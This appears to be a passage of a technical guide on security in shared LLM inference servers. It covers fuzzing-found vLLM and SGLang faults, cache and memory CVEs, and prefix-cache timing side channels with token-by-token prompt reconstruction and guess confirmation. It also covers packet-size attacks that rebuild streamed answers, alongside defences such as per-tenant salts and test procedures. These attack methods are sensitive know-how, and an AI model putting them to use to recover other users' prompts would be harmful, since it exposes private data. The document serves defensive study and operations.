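Two other reports are closer to the ChatGPT case of 2023, but the evidence for them is weaker. The AI Incident Database lists a Meta AI bug that reportedly could have let users see other people's prompts and responses. In May 2026, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek said it was showing them fragments of strangers' chats. Journalists could not reproduce this, and DeepSeek had not commented, according to Rambler's *Пользователи DeepSeek начали видеть чужие переписки с ИИ*. A language model can easily invent a convincing conversation, so a strange fragment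 doesn't prove a leak. A fragment containing a random string that another user had typed would be much stronger evidence.

In at least one case involving the inference engine, the host confirmed the fault. A Groq customer sent 300 requests at temperature 0, gradually raising the number of simultaneous users from one to ten. In *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, the customer reports consistent answers with up to four users and strange tokens above that. Groq replied that it had fixed the cause, a problem with prefix caching. It didn't say whether the wrong cache entries came from other customers.

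### Searching for faults with overlapping requests

The Groq customer found that fault by raising the load and reading the answers. GRIEF, a fuzzer built by Zhao and colleagues, automates this kind of search. (A fuzzer feeds software many varied inputs to make it fail.) Each input to GRIEF is a *trace*, a timed list of events in which clients send requests, cancel them, disconnect or wait. GRIEF changes a trace by shifting the times, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it can line up the part of one trace that fills the cache with the busiest part of another. It keeps the traces that strain the server or produce something odd, and changes those further.

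GRIEF can also send exactly the same prompt at different times and with different neighbours. If the answer changes, the prompt can't be the cause. But rounding might be, so GRIEF applies the near-tie test described earlier before it reports anything. It replays the trace with greedy decoding, finds the first token that differs and calculates

Δ = ln p(replayed token) − ln p(original token)

with both probabilities taken from the replay. If the replay gives the two tokens 49% and 47%, Δ is 0.04, and GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. If it gives them 95% and 0.1%, Δ is 6.9, which rounding is unlikely to explain. GRIEF can also read the server's record of which cache blocks it allocates and reuses. It reports an anomaly in that record only if the anomaly recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns.

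The findings for vLLM 0.18 and 0.19 and SGLang 0.5.10 were:

| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| One request slowing others | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or stall | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The totals add up to 13, but the paper's text gives 15, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The number of confirmed findings is 10 in both places, so that figure is safer to quote. All the tests ran on the researchers' own servers, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often it happens to real users.

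### A fluent wrong answer

For the first type of fault, Zhao and colleagues chose a vLLM bug, CVE-2026-7141. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic problems ten times in each of three conditions: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the bug. The affected answers were stable in the first two conditions and wrong in the third.

In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when it ran alone. With the trigger, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. In another problem, the model found the right answer but then repeated its working until it ran out of room. In a third, it began with "3200" and then correctly worked out 1,240. Neither the user nor the operator gets an error message in any of these cases.

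Zhao and colleagues then replaced the text of the trigger request with two unrelated texts, one of them a long run of digits. The victim's wrong answer stayed the same, bit for bit. The attacker's text therefore did not determine what the victim received, and they conclude that this was neither prompt injection nor a leak of text. This result doesn't fit the paper's overview, which describes the first symptom as a wrong value "copied from another request". The example doesn't fit that description either, since 63 is 48 + 15, and both numbers come from the victim's own problem.

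In the original bug report, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, Zyz3366 (2026) went further, claiming that vLLM hands out KV cache blocks without erasing them and that one user's conversation could "appear verbatim" in another's response. Old data in a free block can leak this way only if the engine lets a request read a position before the request has written its own keys and values there. The experiment with the replaced texts doesn't support the claim about verbatim text.

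Stale data may not have caused the wrong answers. Since August 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) has listed the vulnerability as disputed. The entry states that the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and quotes a third party who attributes the changed answers to rounding differences from ordinary batching. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a later copy of the entry, still lists the dispute and rates the severity at 2.9 out of 10.

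The batching explanation fits the published evidence rather well. The trigger request may have produced a batch shape that the ordinary request did not. Repeating that shape would give the same wrong answer ten times in a row. Triggers of equal length would also give that answer, whatever their text, because many kernels give a request the same result in any batch of a given shape. In the problem about the outfits, the two answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". These wordings seem to have been almost equally probable, and once the wording has changed, a fairly small model can easily get a number wrong later in the answer.

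Zhao and colleagues do report that the engines' developers confirmed all seven findings of this type. GRIEF's check is also supposed to filter out near-ties, but the paper doesn't give the probability gaps for these examples. If the answer still changed when the same traces were replayed in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, rounding would be an unlikely cause, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test. This CVE is therefore weak evidence that stale cache data reached a user.

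### A kernel that read the wrong user's numbers

Another vLLM flaw did let a request receive part or all of another user's result from the same batch, according to an August 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026). The cause was an integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space the program has set aside for it.

The numbers for all the tokens in a batch are stored in one long row, and the kernel calculates where each token's numbers begin. Suppose each token takes up 100 places and the kernel can store only the last four digits of a position. Token 2 starts at position 200. Token 102 should start at 10,200, but the kernel drops the leading 1 and gets 200 again. It then processes token 2's numbers instead of token 102's, and the two tokens may belong to different users. The real limit is in the billions, so the error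 occurs only when a batch contains enough numbers to exceed it.

The person whose data leaks sees nothing unusual. The recipient gets an answer to a question they didn't ask, and might well assume the model had made a mistake. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) rates the severity at 5.3 out of 10, because the impact on confidentiality is high but the attack is difficult. Version 0.27.0 fixes the flaw, which affects every earlier version. Request identifiers and careful bookkeeping in the scheduler would not have prevented it, because the mistake was in the calculation. Until the fix, the only complete protection was to keep different customers' requests out of the same batch.

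### One client who stops everyone else

Faults in shared state can also delay answers instead of changing them. When Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send ordinary requests to a vLLM server, the median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. After the ninth client stopped, the median fell to 12.2 milliseconds.

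The medians imply a slowdown of about 1,550 times, although the paper gives 1,361 times elsewhere. The exact ratio hardly matters because most requests never receive a token.

A long request can delay others by keeping the GPU busy, but here the GPU was idle part of the time. The interfering request created extra work for the CPU at every decoding step, and the operating system kept interrupting the engine core, which schedules all requests. While the engine core is interrupted, no scheduling policy, however fair, can help, and the service seems to users to hang.

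The operator may see little sign of trouble, because the server stays up, logs no errors, and keeps making progress on the interfering client's own requests. A dashboard that shows the time to first token of answered requests would go blank after the first 16, because there would be nothing left to measure. A better measure is the number of requests that have waited longer than some limit, such as five seconds, for a first token. An ordinary rate limit wouldn't stop an attacker who sends one request at a time. The operator could limit the request options that multiply the work at each step, or count them against the client's quota in proportion to the work they add. Giving clients separate replicas would confine the damage to the attacker's own.

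### Adapters that crash the scheduler

In about two minutes, GRIEF also found a way to crash SGLang while it was serving several LoRA adapters. The resulting trace has 53 valid events and combines a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for different adapters and a sudden burst of requests for one of them. The server handled each of these conditions on its own, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters actually loaded. A safety check detected the invalid batch and stopped the whole process, which ended every user's requests. On a freshly started server, the trace caused the crash in about ten seconds.

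The crash is probably better than running a customer's request with the wrong adapter and returning a plausible answer, which the engine might have done without the check. But the cause is hard to find afterwards, because the server processes other requests between the burst and the crash, so the log shows mostly successful responses just before the crash. An operator can replay the sequence if it recorded when each request arrived, how long it was and which adapter it used, but not if it kept only the error message. Until the developers fix such a bug, the operator can serve fewer adapters per replica, which makes the combinations that trigger it less likely.

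### Memory that still holds old data

Clearing memory takes time, so programs and chips often leave old data in place until the next user overwrites it. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast scratch memory between programs, so a second program on the same GPU could read what the first had left. The researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches for some devices, and AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory. As with Rowhammer, the attacker has to run their own code on the GPU, so the flaw mattered most for people who share a GPU with other programs.

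GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM's own code for expanding compressed weights from GGUF files. The code reserved memory for the expanded weights without clearing it, then filled only part of it because it truncated a number that was too large. The rest still held whatever had been in GPU memory before, possibly data from other users' requests, and the engine used it as weights. An attacker would have to work backwards from the model's output to recover that data, which sounds difficult. A damaged answer seems more likely, and the server gives no warning. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.5 up to 0.23.0. GitLab's page of June 2026 listed no solution, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026), published in July, includes a fix.

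The most serious of these memory flaws was in Ollama, a popular program for running open models on your own computer or server. The Hacker News reports that CVE-2026-7482, which the security company Cyera named Bleeding Llama, could let a stranger on the network read the program's entire memory without logging in. Ollama did not check the sizes stated in an uploaded model file against the file's actual length. If the file was shorter than stated, Ollama read past its end into whatever came next in memory and copied that data into a new model file, which the attacker could retrieve.

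This memory can contain readable text, unlike the scraps of GPU data in the vLLM flaw. It may include passwords for other services, system prompts and the conversations of people using the server at the time. If programmers have connected a coding tool to Ollama, the memory can also include files and command output sent by the tool. Users see no sign of the attack. The flaw has a severity of 9.1 out of 10 and probably affects more than 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News, which describes the attack as hypothetical.

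Version 0.17.1 fixes it. Operators should also put Ollama behind a firewall and a gateway that checks credentials, because its interface has no login of its own. More generally, someone who is allowed to send prompts shouldn't automatically be allowed to load models. If a separate process with its own memory converts model files, a mistake there can't reach the memory that holds conversations. (A flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server would get around most of these barriers.)

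### Testing requests in company

To find faults that appear only when requests overlap, an operator needs a spare server with the same engine version, settings and adapters as the real one, and traffic from several invented tenants. The test can go as follows:

1. Give every tenant its own marker, a random string of about 16 letters and digits that no model would produce by chance. Put it in the tenant's prompts and tell the model to repeat it in each answer.
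2. Send each prompt alone at temperature 0 and save the answer with its token probabilities.
3. Send the same prompts together, first as ordinary traffic and then under stress, with cancellations, dropped connections, sudden bursts, mixed adapters and a cache so full that the engine has to preempt requests. Save the exact timing.
4. Search each tenant's answers, chat history and notifications for every other tenant's marker, and for pieces of it.
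5. Compare each answer with the one from step 2. Where they differ, look at the probabilities of the first differing token.
6. Replay the suspicious traces in batch-invariant mode. Then replay them again with the neighbours' text replaced by other text of the same length.

The marker should come after an opening that the tenants' prompts share, because the prefix cache can be shared only between prompts that start with the same text. GRIEF's synthetic prompts have a shared opening and a distinctive ending for this reason. To test adapters, the operator could train a few small ones that each end every answer with a different code word. An answer with the wrong code word would show that the request had run with another customer's adapter.

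| What the test shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Another tenant's marker in an answer | Disclosure |
| A different answer that starts from a near-tie and disappears in batch-invariant mode | Rounding |
| A different answer that remains in batch-invariant mode | Wrongly reused state, or tokens competing for places in the same experts |
| An answer that changes when only the neighbours' text changes | Data from other requests is entering the calculation |
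| Requests that never receive a first token | One request is starving the others |

None of these results is conclusive, except perhaps the first. Batch-invariant modes have faults too, and they replace some kernels, so a bug in a fast kernel could disappear along with the rounding differences. An engineer should therefore investigate a large probability gap even if it disappears in that mode. The marker search and the comparison are both necessary. The marker search would have missed CVE-2026-7141, because another user's text never appeared in the answers, and a comparison of answers would have missed a chat title shown in the wrong account.

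A clean result means more if the test included many requests. If none of n independent requests goes wrong, the operator can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 clean requests, that limit is one in 10,000, which would still allow 100 faults a day on a service that handles a million requests a day. The estimate applies only to traffic like that in the test, and real users will produce combinations that nobody thought to test. It therefore makes sense to keep a few marked accounts on the live service too, and to raise an alarm if one account's marker appears in an answer to another account.

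The operator should add the saved traces to its release tests, since a new engine version can bring back an old bug or add a new one. The operator can also give separate replicas to customers whose data would do the most harm if it leaked. Those customers then share no batch, cache or GPU memory with anyone else, but the operator loses much of the saving from large batches and will have to charge for the replicas.

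## Deciding which users may share a prompt cache

A prefix cache can reveal one user's text to another even when it has no bugs. The first token of a reply arrives sooner when the beginning of the prompt is cached, so anyone who shares the cache can time a reply to test whether somebody else has sent the same text. The attacker has to guess the text and learns only whether the guess was right, but that may be enough to expose a diagnosis or an account number. An operator can prevent this by limiting which users share cache entries, but each limit makes serving somewhat slower and uses more memory.

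### What a fast first token reveals

The time saved depends on how much text matches. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate it from the speed of the hardware. A model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token, and an A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion per second, so processing one token takes at least

14 × 10⁹ / (312 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.045 milliseconds

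Reading the same token's keys and values from the cache takes less than a hundredth as long as computing them. The time saved on one token would usually be too small to detect amid the ordinary variation of an internet connection, but the saving grows with the length of the match. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a 7-billion-weight model on an A100 with prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the shared text was not in the cache and 32.8 when it was. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7. These figures come from the server's own counters, so a remote attacker would see the same difference with network delays added.

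The match has to start at the first token. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the 8,000-token contract from the earlier example and wants to know whether the other side is analysing it with the same service. If the application puts the contract first, or after instructions that the attacker knows, one well-timed request may be enough to find out. The attacker must also know the user's name if the application puts it before the contract.

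The entry must also still be in the cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists lifetimes of 5 minutes for Anthropic, 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI, an hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek. If the cache is shared, a longer lifetime gives an attacker more time to test a guess.

### From confirming a guess to rebuilding a prompt

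Addagada shows that some attackers' aims are vastly harder to achieve than others. The easiest is to confirm a guess. Suppose a bank's assistant turns a form into a prompt with fixed wording and one account number. An attacker who knows the wording can test whether someone has just asked about a particular account, ideally with a single request. Finding an unknown eight-digit number is harder because there are 100 million candidates, or between 10,000 and a million if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch.

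Free text is the hardest for an attacker to reconstruct. vLLM reuses only complete blocks, usually of 16 tokens, so the attacker gets no cache hit until all 16 guesses are correct. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a block has 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible values. SGLang's cache matches token by token, so an attacker can guess one token at a time. Each position has at most 152,000 candidates, and the attacker can use another language model to try the most likely ones first.

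Song and colleagues tried this against a chatbot with a secret system prompt, running on SGLang in a local network. They took 200 target prompts from a collection of more than 350,000 synthetic ones and used the rest to train a model that predicts the next token. A single timing test correctly identified 88% of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of uncached ones. With ten measurements per token, the rates were 99% and 0.3%. The full attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy and needed about 111 requests per token.

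That result is less alarming than it sounds. In the more successful half of the 200 cases, the attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, roughly the first sentence. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens. The predictor was the main obstacle, because the search stopped after 80 wrong guesses at one position. A better predictor would recover more. The attacker also needed a way to send prompts without the chatbot's system prompt in front of them. Otherwise every guess would have come after the system prompt and could not have matched its beginning.

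In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that such an attack would work against a commercial service. In preliminary experiments, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement is also difficult, because the first test puts the attacker's own guess into the cache. A second test would then be fast whatever the victim had sent. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by clearing the cache between measurements, which is much easier on a small test server than on a large service.

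According to Song and colleagues, the attack in *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) exploits a scheduling rule in SGLang that gives priority to the requests with the longest cached beginnings. An attacker who sends several guesses together can see which one the server answers first. Chu and colleagues list success rates of 95% to 99% for this attack, at 148 to 306 requests per token. An operator could remove this signal by changing the scheduling rule, but the difference in response time would remain.

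*InputSnatch* (2024) shows that prompts are easier to recover when the attacker knows their form. Addagada reports that its attacks on medical prompts recovered the disease in 62% of cases but the description of symptoms in only 13.5%, probably because diseases come from a limited list, while people describe symptoms in their own words. Addagada also warns against ranking the published attacks by success rate, since they start with different knowledge and try to recover different things.

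Some applications add a *semantic cache*, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so users can easily tell which occurred. With GPTCache, a popular semantic cache, Song and colleagues distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy in one trial and 95.4% after five. A semantic cache shared between strangers may also leak data directly by returning an answer written for somebody else, including any private details in it.

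### An audit of commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers to find out which ones cached prompts and who shared the cache. For each service, they collected two sets of 250 response times. For the first set, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The second set came from new random prompts, which could not be in the cache. The null hypothesis was that the service did not cache prompts at the level being tested, in which case both sets of times would follow the same distribution.

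They compared the sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two curves:

D = largest value, over all times t, of (share of possible hits faster than t − share of misses faster than t)

If 70% of the possible hits arrive within 100 milliseconds but only 10% of the misses do, D is at least 0.6. With 250 response times in each group, the probability of a gap of D or more by chance is roughly exp(−250 × D²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a D of about 0.27, so a false alarm is very unlikely. But the test can miss a cache that rarely produces a hit. If a provider spreads requests over many servers with separate caches, a prompt stored on one of them will seldom speed up the next request, so the first account sent its prompt up to 25 times.

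Researchers first tested for caching within one account, then for cache sharing between accounts in the same organization, and finally for sharing between unrelated customers. Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization, as both companies' documentation said at the time.

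The audit detected no caching at the other nine providers, but that doesn't prove there was none. DeepSeek did cache prompts and reported the number of cached tokens with each answer, yet the test found no difference in its response times. Those token counts showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. (Liang, the co-founder of Together AI mentioned earlier, is also a co-author of this paper, and the audit detected no caching there.)

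Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the problem in its embedding model. The audit doesn't show how any of these providers shares caches today, so customers should check the current documentation to see whether the cache is per user, per organization or global. If the documentation gives only prices and cache lifetimes, they should ask the provider.

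The test's ability to tell cache hits from misses was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for very short ones. More than half of the services also reported the server's own processing time, often in undocumented fields. At Replicate, these times separated hits from misses perfectly. Operators can easily remove such fields, but customers can still time the whole reply themselves.

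Many applications send all their users' requests through one developer account. The provider treats those users as a single customer, so isolating organizations from each other doesn't protect them from one another. *KeyPooling*, a paper summarized by the security-testing company Promptfoo, observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations set up to share accounts in this way. A company that resells access or builds an application for the public therefore has to separate its own users, even if the provider separates organizations correctly.

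### How much a busy server helps

Most demonstrations of these attacks use fairly quiet servers. On a busy one, other people's requests also speed up or delay each reply, which makes the effect of the cache harder to see. Abu Bakar measured this on the vLLM server mentioned earlier, with real users present throughout. He sent pairs of requests, the first with text that was not in the cache and the second with the same text after it had been cached, and summarized the difference as

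d = (average uncached time − average cached time) / typical spread of the times

Without added load, d was 0.78, and it fell to 0.21 when two background programs sent requests continuously. With four and eight programs it was 0.14 and 0.08, but those further drops could be due to chance. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs on the quieter server and in 63.3% with two programs running, compared with the 50% expected if the cache made no difference.

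An attacker can compensate by repeating the test and taking a majority vote. If each pair comes out in the right order with probability p, and the pairs are independent, the probability that at least five out of nine do is

P = Σ C(9, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 9

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of nine. With p = 0.633, this gives about 80%, compared with about 98% for p = 0.79. To reach 98% on the busier server, the attacker would need about 51 pairs. The load makes the attack several times more expensive but doesn't stop it.

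The formula overstates what an attacker can do in one respect, because testing a guess puts it into the cache, so a real attacker can't simply repeat the test. The pairs also may not be independent, since a burst of traffic can disturb several in a row. But a majority vote ignores the size of each time difference, which a more careful attacker would use. An attacker could also wait for a quiet hour, and Abu Bakar himself says that load is not a defence.

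More load doesn't always hide the signal better. In another of his experiments, the AUC for telling cache hits from misses fell from 0.65 without added load to 0.53 when background requests overlapped about 61% of the test time, but rose to 0.57 when they ran almost continuously. Irregular traffic may disturb the comparison more than a steady load. He also reports that the attack by Wu and colleagues recovered about the same amount of text as the number of simultaneous users grew to roughly 200, but less beyond that because the server dropped cache entries sooner.

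The main result held on a second vLLM setup with two GPUs, where d fell from 3.42 to 0.51 under load. In two small trials with SGLang, d rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and from 0.36 to 0.47, but neither change was statistically significant. SGLang was sharing its GPU with the live vLLM service, so it had no quiet baseline. The study has one author, is still under review and used a single 8-billion-weight model on NVIDIA's small GB10 machines. The exact figures probably won't apply to a large data centre, but the finding is a good reason to test a service at several times of day.

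### Separate caches for separate tenants

The reliable defences prevent users from sharing a prompt cache if they shouldn't learn about each other's prompts. The other defences allow this sharing and try to make it harmless or hard to detect.

| Defence | What a stranger can still learn from the prefix cache | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning prefix caching off | Nothing | The server processes every prompt in full, including the history of each chat |
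| A salt per user | Nothing | Colleagues can't reuse each other's entries |
| A salt per organization | Nothing, although colleagues can test each other's prompts | Organizations can't reuse each other's entries |
| Selective sharing, as in SafeKV | Whatever the detector wrongly treats as harmless | Running the detector, and some lost reuse |
| A minimum shared length | Whether someone sent a guessed text or form entry | Very short matches no longer save time |
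| Delaying cache hits | Any difference the delay fails to hide | Users lose most of the faster response |

A salt is usually the best choice. The block hashes form a chain, so salting the first one is enough to stop identical prompts with different salts from matching. vLLM has offered this since version 0.9 through the `cache_salt` request field. In Addagada's proposed defence, KVGov, the server calculates each tenant's salt from a secret key and the tenant's identity, which adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. In SGLang's tree-shaped cache, giving each tenant a separate root would have the same effect.

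The gateway should set the salt, because it can identify the logged-in user. If it accepts salts from users, an attacker who learns or guesses another tenant's salt can join that tenant's cache. If it omits the salt on one route, all requests on that route share a cache, and no error is reported. An operator can check for this by sending the same long prompt from two test tenants and reading the server's count of cached tokens. The second tenant's request should add nothing to that count. This test is much easier than measuring response times and can run after every change to the gateway.

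A customer who doesn't trust the provider's isolation can get a similar effect by starting every prompt with the same long random string. Nobody else's prompts will match, but the customer's own requests can still reuse each other's cache entries as long as the string stays the same. The string becomes part of the model's input, so it is worth checking that it doesn't make the answers worse.

Separate caches waste more memory and computation when users' prompts have more text in common. If ten lawyers at one firm ask about the 8,000-token contract, one shared copy of its keys and values takes 2.6 GB, whereas ten separate copies take 26 GB of the roughly 150 GB available in the earlier example, leaving room for fewer other requests. Chu and colleagues found that giving each user a separate cache increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3%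 to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

Gu and colleagues expect separate caches for each user to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. Chu and colleagues' data show that this overlap varies with the type of use. In one collection of long chats, the cache reuse rate was 31% within each user's own requests and 9% between users. In a collection of prompts for many tasks, it was zero within each user's requests and 63% between users. A service used mainly for long chats may therefore lose little by separating caches, but an application that puts the same long instructions before every short question loses a lot.

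Addagada suggests sharing the cache for the common instructions and adding the salt only where users' texts begin to differ. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the extrapolated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds, which would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing. vLLM's `cache_salt` can't be added partway through a prompt because it always applies from the first block. Addagada also argues that leaving the common part unsalted gives an attacker nothing useful, but that is true only if the instructions aren't secret, since customers of other applications on the same server could still test guesses about them.

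None of these measures protect a semantic cache, because it compares meanings rather than hashes. The operator has to give each tenant a separate collection of stored answers.

### Letting some text remain shared

SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, tries to separate private text from text that anyone may reuse. Every new cache block starts as private. SafeKV then uses fixed rules to find items such as email addresses and identity numbers, and a small language model to find personal information that the rules miss. If the small model's result is uncertain, the served model checks the text together with the recent conversation. Blocks that pass become available to all users. The checks run in the background, so users don't wait for them.

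In tests with several models, attackers failed to reliably tell cache hits from misses in an average of more than 94% of attempts. SafeKV was also faster than a separate cache for each user. In long chats with Qwen3-235B-A22B, separate caches added 50% to the time to first token compared with full sharing, while SafeKV added 12%. For DeepSeek-R1, separate caches added 118% and SafeKV added 34%.

The remaining failures are hard to accept for sensitive data, especially as the detector detects only personal information. A plan for an unannounced product may be highly confidential without containing any personal information. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple prompts but only about 50% accurate on long ones where privacy depended on the context. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 90% on the long prompts, but it would receive only the cases the small model was unsure about, so it would not catch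 the small model's confident mistakes.

SafeKV's last safeguard monitors the number of different users who reuse a block, divided by the block's total hits. Ten hits from ten users give a ratio of 1, and 100 hits from two users give 0.02. According to one passage of the paper, the system makes a block private again when the ratio becomes unusually high, but according to another, it does so when the ratio stays low. An attacker with one account would tend to lower the ratio and one with many accounts could raise it, so it makes sense to test such a safeguard against both.

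### Making cache hits harder to exploit

Song and colleagues suggest sharing tokens only in groups of several, so that an attacker has to guess more before seeing a signal. vLLM already does this with its blocks, and Addagada notes that version 0.26.0 no longer allows single-token blocks. Grouping makes it impractical to rebuild free text, but it does not protect a form in which the attacker knows everything except one field. It is therefore weakest for templated prompts, which often contain account numbers or diagnoses.

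An operator can also delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. The server still saves computation, but users no longer get faster replies. Choosing the delay is difficult because some uncached requests are very slow, and Chu and colleagues point out that cached replies may have to be delayed to match them to hide the difference. The operator would also have to remove any count of cached tokens from the reply and any discount for them from the bill, since either could show an attacker whether the request hit the cache.

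Rate limits can make reconstructing a prompt too slow, but they do little to stop an attacker from confirming a guess, which takes very few requests. Clearing the cache when a session ends is also only a partial defence, because an attacker can act while the session is open. In Addagada's simulations, two kinds of attack still succeeded in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials with this defence in place.

KVGov adds audits to its salts. It assigns a value to each tenant's data and audits the most valuable tenants most often, with probability

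audit probability = max(0, 1 − λ / value)

The system chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to the number of audits it can run. Suppose three tenants' data have values of 10, 5 and 2, and the operator can audit one tenant at a time. Then λ is 3.33, and the probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and zero. An attacker can expect to gain 3.33 from either of the first two tenants and 2 from the third, so the attacker has no single best target. In a simulation with ten tenants, this method reduced the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits.

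The audits matter much less than the salt. In Addagada's simulations, the salt alone stopped every attack on the prefix cache because, by design, a request can never match a cache entry created with a different salt. But audits can help an operator notice a missing salt or an account that sends long series of nearly identical prompts.

### A rule by type of data

People should share a cache only if each of them may know that one of the others has sent the text. An operator can apply this rule to the main types of data as follows:

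| Type of data | Who may share the cache |
|---|---|
| Public text, such as published laws or open-source manuals | Everyone, unless it would be sensitive to know that somebody is using it |
| A company's secret system prompt and descriptions of its tools | Users of that company's application, if they can't send prompts without the system prompt in front |
| Ordinary business documents | Members of one organization, or of one team if teams keep secrets from each other |
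| Private source code | People who already have access to that code |
| Health, legal or financial records, and forms with personal details | One user |
| Text that even the same user's other sessions shouldn't reveal, for example on a shared account | One conversation, or no reuse at all |

When a prompt contains several types of content, the type with the strictest sharing rule determines who may share the cache. A hospital's assistant may begin every prompt with the same harmless instructions, but `cache_salt` applies to the whole prompt, so if a patient's record follows them, each user needs a separate salt. Users then can't share the cached instructions either, and recomputing them for each user may take a lot of computation if they are long.

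Operators often can't tell what a prompt contains, so a salt per user is a sensible default for a consumer chat service. Strangers have no reason to share a cache, and most reuse comes from each person's own chat history. For business customers, a salt per organization is reasonable if the operator documents it clearly and lets customers ask for narrower groups. Operators should share a semantic cache between users only for questions whose answers are public and the same for everyone.

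## Streaming answers without revealing them to a network observer

Anyone who can watch a user's connection, such as an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, can record the size and arrival time of every packet. They don't need an account with the service or a cache shared with the user. Encryption hides the words, but if the service sends each token as soon as it is ready, the size and timing of the packets vary with the text. Researchers have used this variation to identify topics and sometimes to reconstruct answers. It is less clear how well these attacks would work on real traffic, where sensitive conversations are rare and false alarms could greatly outnumber them.

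### What encryption leaves visible

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, usually adds the same number of bytes to every message:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

A streamed token travels inside a small message whose other fields hardly change, so the observer can subtract their size from the packet's to estimate the token's length. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these fields take up 102 bytes on DeepSeek's chat website. DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", which would produce packets of 107 and 109 bytes.

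DeepSeek's API puts up to three tokens in a packet, with about 264 bytes of fixed text for each token. An 804-byte packet therefore holds three tokens totaling 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264 = 12). Timing adds information, because tokens that arrive in a quick burst usually come from the same decoding step.

### Rebuilding the text

In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn a list of token lengths into plausible sentences. Their attack on AI assistants, described in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, responded by adding a field of random length to every streamed token. The attack also relied on OpenAI's API putting exactly two tokens in each packet, and OpenAI has since varied that number.

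Zhang and colleagues built a more flexible attack that works in four steps:

1. The attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records conversations together with their packets.
2. A classifier guesses the victim's topic and finds the recorded conversations whose packets look most similar.
3. A local language model writes an answer in the same style, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
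4. Another model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guess to the application, checks how closely the packets match, and repeats the process up to three times.

They report success in 95% of cases, but they count any recovery with at least 50% average similarity as a success. That threshold is low for their medical data, where the prompts followed a fixed form. The recorded examples already had a similarity in meaning of 0.94 to the victim's prompts, and the attack raised this to 0.96 at most.

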